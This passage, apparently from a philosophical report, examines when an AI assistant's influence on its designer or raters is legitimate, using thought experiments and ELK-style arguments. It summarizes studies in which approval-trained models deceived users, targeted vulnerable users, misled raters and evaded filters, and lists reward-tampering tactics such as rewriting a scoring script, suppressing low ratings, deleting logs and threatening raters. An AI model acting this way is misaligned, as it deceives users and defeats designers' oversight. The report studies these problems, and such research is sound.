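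Training an assistant on approval is very similar, because it favours whatever earns high ratings, whether that is a good argument or a compliment. Klenk's criterion therefore lets us question a designer's approval without relying on the designer. We can investigate whether training selected the assistant's methods because they showed people reasons or just because they worked. But the criterion is more useful as a reason for suspicion than as proof of manipulation, because a strict reading would count nearly everything an approval-trained assistant does as manipulative, including its honest explanations, which training also selected for their ratings.

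### Bob before and Bob after

The conspiracy example from Carroll and colleagues shows how much the choice of judge matters. At each step, the AI can show Bob conspiracy content, which puts him in the influenced state, or do nothing, which returns him to the natural state. As before, he rates seeing the content −100 in the natural state and +100 in the influenced state.

If the AI exposes Bob at every one of H steps, and he rates each exposure from the state he is in at the time, the total is

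−100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

The total is 0 after two steps, 100 after three and 800 after ten. If Bob rates being left alone at 0, converting him and leaving him alone tie at two steps, and converting him scores higher from the third step on. If he rates being left alone at 10 per step, leaving him alone scores higher at two steps, by 20 to 0, but converting him still scores higher at three, by 100 to 30.

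A single version of Bob could instead judge the whole sequence. Over ten steps of constant exposure, the possible judges give these totals:

| Judge | First exposure | Each later exposure | Total | Preferred policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bob before | −100 | −100 | −1,000 | Leave him alone |
| Bob after | +100 | +100 | +1,000 | Expose him |
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 | +100 | +800 | Expose him |
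| Bob as he would be under inaction | −100 | −100 | −1,000 | Leave him alone |

Relying on Bob's judgment after the influence is even worse than adding up his ratings as he gives them. It makes conversion optimal for an AI that plans only one step ahead, because the first exposure is enough to make Bob approve of it. For the same reason, his conversion would pass an endorsement test that consulted him afterward.

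One could object that if natural Bob hated the prospect of conversion so much, he would have rated it far below −100, perhaps low enough to outweigh all the later gains. Carroll and colleagues answer that influenced Bob could then raise his own ratings, and the two would keep making their ratings more extreme forever. They also note that the sum makes sense only if ratings from the two versions of Bob are comparable, which philosophers and economists dispute.

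We can't tell from the numbers whether informing Bob would help, because they don't separate his beliefs from his preferences. If influenced Bob likes the content because he thinks it is true, a patient explanation might return him to his earlier view. But if he has also learned to distrust anyone who offers such explanations, he will take this one as further evidence of the conspiracy.

"Bob before" and "Bob under inaction" agree in the table because Bob starts in the natural state. Suppose he starts as a conspiracy theorist instead. "Bob before" then wants as much of the content as possible, so an AI that serves him will keep exposing him to it and, if he recovers by chance, will convert him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. "Bob under inaction" would recover after one step and object to every exposure from then on. But he recovers only because the example assumes that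 conspiracy theorists return to normal when the AI leaves them alone, and many real people would not.

### Going back to an earlier designer

The formula already contains the natural repair, because it depends on what the baseline designer would endorse. An example from Carroll and colleagues shows what this achieves. Alice has health problems, and she tells her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant has learned in training that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. It soothes her, she returns to fast food, and she is truly satisfied.

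Final Alice endorses what happened, but if she had known at the start what the assistant was going to do, she would surely have refused. The test's baseline is Alice at the start, so the assistant can't manufacture consent by persuading her to approve afterwards.

This protection disappears if we move the baseline forward after each approved influence. Suppose the office assistant's designer initially gives accuracy 90% of the weight in a rating and agreeableness 10%. The designer doesn't mind any influence that moves this balance by up to 5 percentage points from its current position. After twelve monthly shifts of 5 points toward agreeableness, each acceptable to the designer of that month, accuracy has 30% of the weight. The designer from the start of the year would have rejected a drop from 90% to 30%, so we should ask that designer about the whole year's policy.

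An early baseline doesn't help if the manipulation came before it. For example, an earlier version of the assistant might have spent the previous year flattering the same designer. Asking for the designer's preferences again won't fix this because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, once an AI has locked someone into a state, they may just repeat that they want to stay in it. In such cases, the baseline should predate the designer's first contact with the system or its predecessors.

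Something other than an AI may also have distorted the designer's standards. For example, years of working for a bad employer might have taught them to value speed and ignore mistakes. The endorsement test will then approve influences that serve a poor purpose. This is a defect in a test of good influence, but a smaller one in a test of tampering, because an agent can respect a designer's reward process even when the designer wants the wrong thing from it.

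But an early baseline can exclude legitimate changes of mind. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a client's preferences once and then serves them indefinitely. If the client initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot encourages those patterns, even if he would later have come to question them. Similarly, a designer may decide in June, after reading hundreds of complaints, that short answers were a mistake, but under a January baseline, short answers may still count as what the designer wants.

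The informing procedure can solve part of this problem. If complaints changed the designer's mind in June, showing them to the January designer may have the same effect. Alice might have relaxed her diet because her doctor gave her good news, and the earlier Alice could be told that news too. The problem remains when a change of mind depends on living through something. A designer who has spent six months teaching new staff may value patience in an answer for reasons that no summary of those months would convey.

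The earlier self can also be too willing to endorse influence. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry, and he will then hate it, rating each further step at −10. His earlier self would endorse this. Using the baseline protects the designer's original aims, but it ignores the preferences of the later self, who has to live with the result.

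We could instead consult the designer as they would be today if the assistant had never influenced them. This designer would have read the complaints and taught the new staff. But they would lack any good lessons they had learned from the assistant, and working out how a year without it would have gone raises the difficulty with hypotheticals that Christman conceded. The baseline designer with an updated set of facts is probably good enough for an assistant that has been in use for only a few weeks, but neither choice is satisfactory after several years.

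### Acceptance that doesn't count

Bernard Williams offered a different approach to judging political power. Rulers often justify their position with a story, for instance that the people below them are naturally suited to obey, and those people may sincerely accept it. Williams argued in the posthumous collection *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) that their acceptance doesn't count as support if it results from the power the story is meant to justify. He called this the critical theory principle.

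In the office assistant's case, the principle discounts the flattered designer's approval because the flattery caused it, so we don't have to find out whether the designer would still approve after a briefing. This avoids Christman's objection to Young, because it doesn't matter how firmly the designer identifies with their new standards. It also gives us a reason to use a baseline designer, whose approval the assistant can't have produced.

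Williams recognized that the hard part is deciding what "produced by" means. If the assistant gives its designer a sound argument for plain prose and the designer agrees, the assistant has produced that agreement too. Discounting it would rule out all learning from the assistant. To count agreement that comes from good arguments, we need to distinguish the ways power can produce acceptance, which is very close to distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate influence.

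In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams made the idea more precise by asking whether the people who accept the story would give up the belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. This question resembles Young's test and is open to Christman's objection to that test, because the most thoroughly manipulated people might keep the belief.

The principle is also about coercive power, such as a state's power over its subjects. A designer can usually switch the assistant off, so the comparison is strongest where people depend on an AI system and would find it hard to refuse. And the principle discounts only acceptance that the power in question produced. If an advertising campaign rather than the assistant gave the designer a taste for flattery, their approval still counts. It seems sensible to treat successive versions of an assistant as one power, because otherwise each version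 could rely on consent that the last one had produced.

Despite these limits, the principle is useful for assigning the burden of proof. When an agent has had both a reason and an opportunity to shape the designer's approval, that approval should count for little until somebody has checked where it came from. Discounting the approval doesn't show that the influence was bad, but it leaves the influence without the endorsement that the test requires for legitimacy.

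### Training on approval

Experiments show that training on approval can expose weaknesses in the people who give it. Two studies from 2024 used models much weaker than today's, but they remain useful because they measured the effect directly.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. The conversations had about 128,000 starting points and covered therapy, travel bookings, advice about risky actions and political questions. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to encourage drug use when a therapy client wanted encouragement. It also learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.

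The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users vulnerable, meaning those users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize them from their background and gave harmful encouragement only to them, and appropriate advice to everyone else. A designer who read 20 of its conversations at random would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no vulnerable users. The model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

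The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model then steered users away from booking, which was harder to detect. An informed designer would need to know about such substitutions, because a report that the lying had stopped would be true but very misleading.

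All of these users were simulated, and most had fixed weaknesses that the model exploited without changing their standards. In the advice conversations, the model came closer to changing the users' standards. A simulated user could take a risky action, enjoy it, and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the action's bad consequences so that more users would take it.

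*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training models on people's judgments. Human raters had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether an answer was correct, and the researchers compared their decisions with the true answers. After training, the model was better at convincing the raters but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on questions about long passages and 18.3 points on programming problems.

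These raters wanted correct answers throughout, but the trained model made errors harder for them to see. Showing them the true answers would presumably have changed their verdicts, so an informing procedure can undo this kind of manipulation. Manipulation is harder to undo when people like what the model is doing to them.

A commercial example followed in April 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to trials with a small number of users, which had favoured the update.

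*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. An assistant trained on their ratings would have learned to keep flattering users.

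Designers can't count on ordinary testing to reveal such manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A model could therefore behave well with testers while flattering the designer who rates it every day.

The effects can also outlast the conversation. The shifts in moral judgment that short chatbot conversations produced, for example, lasted two weeks. That experiment steered people deliberately and didn't train a model on their approval, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training changes a rater's standards. But it suggests that a night's sleep before the verdict, as in the neutral briefing, wouldn't be long enough for a designer who had just had such a conversation.

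## What if the informed designer would give no single verdict?

Even an unmanipulated designer might endorse an influence after one fair briefing and reject it after another. The formula V(D0, P, m(i)) returns a verdict for each informing procedure P, so it classifies an influence unambiguously only if every reasonable procedure leads to the same verdict.

### How one designer can reach two verdicts

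The order in which people learn things can affect what they come to value. In Carlsmith's example in *On the limits of idealized values*, someone meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics and cryptocurrency, moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and makes libertarian friends. Had they met somebody else that year, they might now have different values. Carlsmith suspects that idealized reflection could be path-dependent in the same way. Two versions of you could eventually read all the same books and still disagree because they read them in a different order.

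Someone who follows the rules of probability reaches the same belief whichever order they learn two pieces of evidence in. No comparable rule specifies how a preference should respond to a fact, so a designer who hears about slow answers before wrong ones, and comes to care mainly about speed, hasn't necessarily made a mistake that we could correct.

Even if the order of the facts is fixed, the designer could learn them by reading a report, questioning a programmer or spending a week rating answers. Requiring that the briefing have a neutral description doesn't narrow the choice much, because many briefings meet this requirement, and nothing about reward processes makes two hours with a programmer better than three.

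The designer's own aims can also conflict. A designer may want ratings to be accurate but also want nervous users to feel comfortable, and more facts may not settle how to weigh these aims. Carlsmith argues that if our present knowledge can't tell us what to want for its own sake, complete knowledge won't either. Such conflicts probably explain much of why the order and format of the facts affect the designer's verdict, since the order matters little when the designer's aims clearly favour one side.

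Varying the order can reveal this problem but can't remove it. If the taster's favourite in Sobel's ice cream test keeps changing with the order of the flavours, even after any trace of toothpaste has worn off, the testers have learned that the taster has no stable favourite.

### Can one person judge every alternative?

In the 1990s several philosophers raised a related problem for full-information theories of a person's good, such as Railton's. Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that such theories are unworkable. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post that applies the debate to Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition, describes four of Sobel's objections.

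One problem is that there are "too many voices". People's outlooks change, so your fully informed self at thirty may disagree with your fully informed self at fifty. Choosing one of them seems arbitrary, and combining their advice requires a way to weigh one outlook against the other.

Sobel argues that we can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one can make us unable to judge another fairly, as with the many first kisses. The idealized person might get around this by living each life in turn, forgetting it before starting the next, and recovering all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life from a very different outlook may be nothing like living it, and the process might drive the person insane. Another objection is that someone who had experienced near-perfection might decide that their ordinary self was better off dead, much as we might think we would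 be better off dead after severe brain damage.

A two-hour briefing is unlikely to drive a designer insane or make them despise ordinary life. Conflicting voices are a more realistic problem, since a designer may see things differently before and after a product launch. The problem of experience arises when the designer can understand a lesson only by living through it.

Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) questions whether one judge could appreciate all the alternatives. In a review, Norlin (1995) explains the worry with two choices. Choosing licorice ice cream over peach leaves your tastes as they were. But choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness also means choosing which sensibilities to have. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so "chameleon-like" that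 they had no personality on which to base a preference.

Rosati also objects that you might not care what this adviser wants for you. The adviser needs empathy to understand how your bluntness hurts your friends. If you have none, you may care no more about the adviser's wishes than someone who hates chocolate cares about the wishes of an imaginary chocolate lover.

Most influences on a reward process are like the choice of ice cream, because a designer can compare two scoring scripts without becoming a different person and can usually judge a change in someone else's standards without adopting them. Rosati's worry applies more directly when the designer is also the rater, who is then choosing which standards to have.

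There are good replies to both philosophers. Norlin points out that Rosati raises difficulties for the ideal adviser but doesn't prove that one is impossible, and that her arguments don't affect theories that require only as much knowledge as the person could have. *Against utilitarianism*, an online reconstruction of Sobel's argument, finds that the argument works only if the judge must never err, and rejects that requirement. Sobel wrote in 2009 that informed-desire accounts were still the most plausible available.

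These replies help the endorsement test because it requires knowledge of only one mechanism, not of every possible life. This smaller requirement makes the informed designer easier to imagine, but it also lets many versions of the designer count as informed. "Everything there is to know" at least seems to describe a single state of knowledge, whereas many different states of knowledge could be enough to understand a mechanism.

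### The reluctant poet

Two viewpoints can conflict even when neither rests on a mistake. Derek, the would-be poet in the example from Carroll and colleagues, will hate the life his AI assistant pushes him into.

Suppose Derek knows all this beforehand and still wants to write, because he cares more about poetry than about being happy. The assistant tells him nothing false. Once he is a poet, he knows just as much as before but wishes he could stop. Carroll and colleagues call a problem "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is optimal by every reward function the person could come to have. Bob's case with the conspiracy videos also fits this definition, but there we can at least try to correct his beliefs, whereas Derek has no false belief to correct.

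One response is to side with the person who has to live the life. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* argues that how good a life is for you depends on how you feel about it while leading it, and that how you would have felt about it if you had never led it is irrelevant. This supports the unhappy poet. However, this principle is about well-being, and a reward process can serve its purpose without making the designer happy.

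A designer might ask the office assistant to pass on every harsh criticism from users so that errors get corrected. Six months later, the ratings might be more accurate, but the designer might dread opening the file. Under the formula, we consult the baseline designer, who was willing to put up with this. But a fully informed baseline designer also knows how miserable they will become and has to decide how much that matters. Their answer might depend on whether they had read a summary or spent an hour with the file. So even if we avoid a conflict between the designer's earlier and later selves by fixing when we consult them, the designer at that time may still reach conflicting verdicts.

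### Too many ideal selves

Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, argues that informing people can increase the number of answers. Information reveals things you would want if you knew about them, such as a fruit you have never tasted, and these add to the lives you could reasonably choose. It also removes some desires, as when you stop wanting to drink a glass of what you thought was gin because you learn that it contains petrol.

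Horne's main example is Greenie, who wants health, good relationships and intellectual stimulation, and very strongly wants to protect the environment. Her idealized selves include a conservationist, a marine biologist, a climate scientist, a banker who invests in green technology, and an eco-terrorist who finds the work meaningful and loves her comrades. All of them develop desires that Greenie already has.

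Perhaps one ideal Greenie could appreciate all these lives, but if she found them equally attractive, her advice wouldn't help the actual Greenie choose. If no single mind could appreciate them all, there are several ideal Greenies, and some of them disgust each other.

We might try to break the tie, for example by preferring the ideal self with the most elegant set of values. Horne replies that if elegance is part of being ideal, all the ideal selves already have it. If it isn't, we have brought in a value from outside the person, which is hard to justify in a theory based on that person's own desires.

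Horne doubts that choosing the ideal self closest to the actual one would identify a single self, because we could measure closeness by how many desires survive, how strong they are or how long the person has held them. Horne also asks why the actual self should have this authority, when we idealize people because they are often wrong about what they want. The equivalent tie-breaker for the designer might be to choose the informing procedure that changes them as little as possible.

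The question about authority is less troubling for a designer, because the actual designer started the project that the reward process serves, and that is a good reason to stay near their aims. Closeness is still hard to measure, since two briefings could each change the designer slightly, in opposite directions.

### Ten briefings about one lesson

In the earlier example, the office assistant uses fair examples to teach the rater to prefer plain prose. The rater used to give elegant answers a 5 and plain ones a 4, and now does the reverse. The designer is a different person, who values both ease and elegance and has never ranked them.

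Suppose there are five defensible ways to inform this designer. Each covers the same evidence: measurements showing that staff read plain answers faster, and letters from clients who liked the old style. Either the measurements or the letters can come first, so there are ten procedures.

| How the designer learns about the lesson | Measurements first | Letters first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reads a written report | Endorse | Endorse |
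| Questions an independent programmer | Endorse | Reject |
| Interviews the rater | Endorse | Endorse |
| Discusses it with colleagues | Endorse | Endorse |
| Reads fifty answers in each style | Reject | Reject |

Seven procedures lead to endorsement and three to rejection. The order matters only when the designer questions the programmer, because a designer who has just read the letters spends the two hours asking about style. Reading a hundred answers leads to rejection in either order, because by the end the designer misses the elegant ones. In every case the designer knows that plain answers save time and that clients liked the old style, but the verdicts differ on whether the time saved is worth losing that style.

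### Four rules for a split verdict

| Rule | Verdict on the lesson | What it permits | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unanimity | Not legitimate | Influences that pass under every procedure | One unusual procedure can block a good influence |
| Majority | Legitimate | Influences that pass under more than half | The result depends on how we count procedures |
| Three-valued answer | No settled answer | Influences that pass under nearly all | Much useful teaching stays unapproved |
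| The actual designer chooses the procedure | Depends on the choice | Influences that pass under the chosen procedure | The designer's flaws can affect the choice |

**Unanimity** is the safest rule if wrongly allowing an influence is much worse than wrongly forbidding it. Like ParetoUD, it gives every version of the person a veto, but here every version is well informed. It also becomes stricter as we think of more procedures. If each procedure had an independent 95% chance of leading to endorsement, an influence would be endorsed under all of them about 60% of the time with ten procedures, and about 8% of the time with fifty. Real verdicts from one designer would be correlated, so the decline would be slower, but adding a procedure can never make approval easier.

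Majority rule allows the lesson. Horne considers a similar proposal, in which each ideal self votes on what the actual person should do. The votes of extreme selves might cancel out, leaving Greenie with one of the more moderate careers, and Horne is fairly confident that some voting method could deal with ties. Horne mainly objects that the result would be too remote from the actual person. Nobody could work it out in time to act on it, and even if they could, it might not move the actual person, because selves on the winning side can have incompatible reasons.

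This could happen with the lesson. Perhaps four of the seven endorsements come from thinking that speed outweighs elegance, and the other three from thinking that plain prose is more elegant anyway. The lesson wins seven to three, but no more than four of the endorsements share a reason.

Counting the votes is an even bigger problem, because there is no natural number of ways to inform a designer. Suppose reading forty answers in each style and reading sixty count as separate procedures, and both lead to rejection in either order. That adds four votes against the lesson, and the result is a tie at seven. Adding a version with seventy answers makes it nine to seven against, though nobody has learned anything new about the lesson.

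A parliament would allow more compromise than a simple vote. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* describes a model, inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which extrapolated versions of a person vote and make trades. The three designers who reject the lesson might accept it if the assistant kept the elegant style for letters to clients. But someone still has to choose the members, and the post warns that choosing them at random could lead to "a vote by the mad". It also suggests that a parliament may work better for estimating what a person values than for defining it.

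The **three-valued answer** applies the same high threshold to endorsement and rejection. If e of n procedures lead to endorsement, and k is a threshold above n/2, the verdict is

endorse if e ≥ k; reject if e ≤ n − k; otherwise, no settled answer

With ten procedures and k = 8, the lesson has no settled answer. The assistant still may not teach it, but the designer can now distinguish the lesson from a rewritten script that all ten procedures reject. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition handles disagreement among many people similarly, acting only where most of their informed wishes agree. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, but people might disagree about pizza toppings.

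The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, since the difference between seven endorsements and eight is unimportant, and it still has the problem of how to count procedures. But if k is well above half, the rule at least doesn't turn approval into rejection because of a small change in the list.

The remaining rule lets **the actual designer choose the procedure**. It follows Horne's own solution, that we should do what our chosen ideal self would want us to do, where we imagine choosing with all our ideal selves in view. Horne compares the chosen self to a trustee, who acts in our interest without taking instructions from us. An obvious objection is that this rule relies on people's actual judgment, and we idealized them because that judgment is unreliable. Horne answers that every candidate is already informed and coherent, so the actual person is only choosing among good advisers. The person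 might choose one that alarms us, and Horne allows that Greenie could look at the eco-terrorist and feel that this was what she had always been looking for.

A designer who chooses a procedure after seeing all ten verdicts is in effect choosing the verdict, since a designer who likes the lesson can pick the written report. Choosing beforehand prevents this, but then the designer can't see all the alternatives, as Horne's solution assumes they can. A designer whom the assistant has already flattered may choose badly at either time. Horne accepts that the solution works only if the person would make a definite choice, so it can't help a designer who is just as torn about procedures as about verdicts.

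"No settled answer" seems the most accurate verdict on this lesson. The count of seven to three depends on our list, and the designer hasn't decided how much elegance is worth. They can still decide, and may reasonably allow the lesson, but since no fact about an informed designer settles the question, they will then be choosing what the reward process is for.

### Is a vague boundary good enough?

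Carlsmith considers tolerating such vagueness. Some people are bald, even though nobody can say exactly how little hair that takes. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* goes further and argues that we should distrust a theory of heaps that gave a precise answer about every pile of sand. Many comparisons are also easy. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* readily prefers a day with a good book to a day of being beaten up by angry baboons.

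Carlsmith adds that your idealized selves could disagree about a great deal while hardly any of them wanted to spend their lives eating bricks. Designers have similar points of agreement. Under nearly any defensible procedure, they would reject an assistant that:

- rewrites its script to return a 5 every time
- stops low ratings from reaching the script
- deletes the logs that would reveal an error
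- threatens raters

The first three break the connection between the assistant's work and its reward, or keep the designer from repairing it. A designer who still wants the reward to measure the work gains nothing from them, and so has no conflicting considerations that the order of the briefing could affect. Threats could conceivably produce accurate ratings, but few designers would accept threats as a way to get them.

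At the other extreme, the designer would endorse an accurate bug report that leaves the repair to them, or an honest question about an ambiguous request, under nearly any procedure. Most unclear cases involve influences that replace one reasonable standard with another, or that serve one of the designer's aims while setting back another. The test is therefore fairly precise about interference with code and records, but much less precise about persuasion.

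Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about living with such ambiguity, because people generally manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of changing selves. Their optimism is reasonable when the effects are small and someone can reverse them. Horne observes that it is sensible to toss a coin to choose between two equally appealing cereals, but not between two lives. A change in a rater's standards can be closer to the choice between lives. A rater who scores 200 answers a week produces about 10,000 ratings a year, and training on them can spread the new standard to everyone who uses the assistant.

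Training also makes unclear cases more common than they would be by chance, because it favours whatever raises the reward. If designers penalize clear tampering, the influences that still raise the reward will tend to be the unclear ones. Something like this happened in the booking experiment, where filtering out the lies led the model to a subtler tactic. Even if only one in a hundred possible influences were unclear, a trained agent might use the unclear ones far more often than the rest.

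## Can an agent predict what the informed designer would say?

Even if the informed designer would give a definite verdict on every influence, an agent could follow the endorsement test only if it could predict those verdicts and would stop when it expected a rejection. One assistant might correctly predict that its designer would reject rewriting the scoring script, but do it anyway. Another might avoid everything it expects the designer to reject, but still teach raters something the designer would reject because it wrongly expects approval.

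We often can't tell from an agent's behavior whether it ignored the designer's verdict or never worked it out. The two failures need different remedies, because better information about the designer might improve the lessons but wouldn't protect the script.

### What the training data contain

Designers can't build a predictor in the usual way, by training a model on many influences labeled with the informed designer's verdicts, because the informed designer is hypothetical and no such labels exist. They have records of what actual people said and did, such as ratings, complaints and approvals of code changes. But those people understood only part of what was going on, so a model trained on the records learns to predict how partly informed people react.

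Suppose the office assistant's designer has approved or rejected 1,000 changes to the reward process after a quick look at each, and a full briefing would have reversed 30 of these decisions. A model that perfectly reproduces the designer's original decisions would agree with the informed designer 97% of the time. It would be wrong in the 30 cases where understanding the mechanism changes the decision, which are the cases the endorsement test is for.

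Someone could fully brief the designer on a sample of the changes, and the designer's informed verdicts would supply some labels for the predictor. However, this works only for mechanisms that people can explain. The predictor would have to generalize from these to mechanisms that nobody has managed to explain.

### Many wants fit the same behaviour

An agent could instead infer what the designer wants, then predict what someone with those wants would say if they knew the facts. Researchers call the first step inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward function from behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone can't determine the reward function.

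They describe a person by a pair (p, R). The reward function R represents what the person wants. The planner p turns wants into behaviour, and it includes all the person's biases and mistakes. If π is the person's policy, a pair is compatible with the behaviour when

p(R) = π

For every policy π and every reward function R, some planner makes this equation true, because we can choose a planner that produces π regardless of the reward function. More observation wouldn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

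Suppose the office assistant's designer gives high ratings to flattering answers. Several accounts of the designer predict the same ratings:

| What the designer wants | How this leads to the ratings | What would serve the designer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate answers | Compliments distort their judgment | Fewer compliments |
| Agreeable answers | They rate sensibly | More compliments |
| Nothing in particular | They would rate this way whatever they wanted | It makes no difference |
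| Disagreeable answers | They always choose the opposite of what they want | Insults |

Most people would dismiss the last two accounts as absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, doesn't justify doing so. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Applying a compatible pair's planner to its reward function gives the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. The "nothing in particular" account consists of little more than the policy and a reward of zero, so it is about as simple as a compatible pair can be. A realistic account has to describe the person's aims and biases separately, which they argue takes a longer program.

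The perverse designer in the last row is just as hard to exclude. For any planner p, we can define an opposite planner −p, which treats every reward function as its negative:

−p(R) = p(−R)

Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so someone who wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way behaves identically. Reversing both parts adds very little to the program's length, so simplicity gives us almost no reason to prefer a realistic account to the reversed one.

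The argument from simplicity isn't fully rigorous, because program length depends on the programming language. We could invent a language in which the realistic account has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out by assuming a "reasonable" language, but acknowledge that defining "reasonable" is a long-standing open problem. A wrong guess could lead to a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result on corrupted rewards which implies that, whatever policy an agent follows, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible. Behaviour doesn't exclude any reward function, so it doesn't exclude that one.

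They conclude that an agent needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or how they plan that can't be learned from observation. People evidently share some of these, because they often agree about when someone is being irrational. A designer could supply one by telling the agent that ratings made after reading the logs are better evidence of what the designer wants than ratings made in ten seconds.

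Armstrong and Mindermann also use planners to define when an agent overrides a person's preferences. An agent does this when it pushes the person towards situations in which their behaviour serves their own reward function very badly. The flattered designer fits this definition well if they want accurate answers, since the compliments lead them to give ratings that work against that aim. If they want agreeable answers, the compliments override nothing. The definition can't tell us what the designer wants, so we have to settle that before we can use it.

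The endorsement test is a little less vulnerable to this problem than a direct attempt to infer someone's preferences, because what the designer would say after a specified briefing is a form of behaviour. An observer who knew what the designer would do in every situation would know what they would say, without having to decide what they really want. Real agents see people in far fewer situations, and rarely straight after a full briefing, so they have to extrapolate, which requires some view of what the designer wants and where their judgment fails. The problem also returns if the briefing is meant to correct the designer's reasoning as well as their ignorance, because somebody then has to decide which parts of the reasoning are mistaken.

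### Answers that people would believe

To predict the designer's verdict, the agent also needs an accurate account of the mechanism. It may already have much of this information, because it often has to predict what its actions will do. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to report what it knows about things people can't see.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of the SmartVault, an AI-controlled building that protects a diamond. The AI considers many sequences of actions, and a prediction model forecasts what a camera in the vault would show after each. People judge whether the forecast looks good. Some sequences would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the forecast would still look good. To forecast the video correctly, the model must somehow represent the tampering, so the model contains this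 information even though the video doesn't show it.

The obvious solution is to add a component, the reporter, that answers questions using the prediction model's internal computation. People can train it on simple break-ins where they are sure what happened, but this doesn't ensure that it will answer honestly about complicated ones, because at least two kinds of reporter would do well in training. A direct translator translates the model's inferences into human terms. A human simulator answers with its prediction of what a person who saw the video and the actions would believe. Their answers are identical whenever that person would be right. If a robber steals the diamond and fools the camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

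Both reporters fit the training data equally well, so the data can't favour the translator. If the people who label the data make even one mistake, the simulator fits better because it reproduces the mistake. Christiano and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which one player proposes a training method and another looks for a way it could fail. The human simulator is one such possible failure, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter training would produce.

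An agent that learns to predict the informed designer's verdicts faces the same ambiguity. Suppose the office assistant's designer trains it on verdicts about 200 influences, each given after a careful briefing by a programmer. The assistant could learn to predict what the designer would say if they understood the mechanism, or what they would say after a briefing by this programmer. The two predictions match as long as the programmer finds everything important. But suppose a lesson in plain prose also makes raters overlook invented citations, and the programmer would never discover this. Then the first prediction may be "reject" and the second "endorse".

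Rejection is easier to predict than endorsement. Christiano and colleagues point out that people who learn that the diamond is gone can reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked. A designer could similarly reject many influences after a few honest answers to plain questions, such as whether the score still depends on the ratings. Good answers to those questions wouldn't be enough for endorsement, because there could still be a problem that nobody asked about.

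### The honesty theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this worry into a theorem. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is what the agent considers most likely. In symbols, an answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest if, for every other possible value ŷ,

P_A(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ P_A(Y = ŷ | what the agent observes)

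where P_A stands for the agent's own probabilities. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time gives an honest decision even when they are wrong. An honest prediction of the designer's verdict could be wrong in the same way. Friedl and colleagues prove that the two properties coincide for sufficiently capable agents whose observations are enough to determine the answer, under some technical conditions.

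In their model, an evaluator rewards an answer if it matches the evaluator's own best guess. An agent is robustly capable if it earns as much reward as possible in every relevant set of conditions. The theorem makes these assumptions about training:

- the evaluator makes no mistakes in the training conditions, but would make some in other conditions
- the reward depends only on the evaluator's best guess
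- the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in the training conditions

Under these assumptions, training may produce an evaluation simulator, which gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe, instead of an honest agent. Both agents earn the maximum reward in training, so a strategy that does not distinguish between agents with maximum reward could produce either one. Such a strategy therefore cannot guarantee honesty, even if all the feedback is correct.

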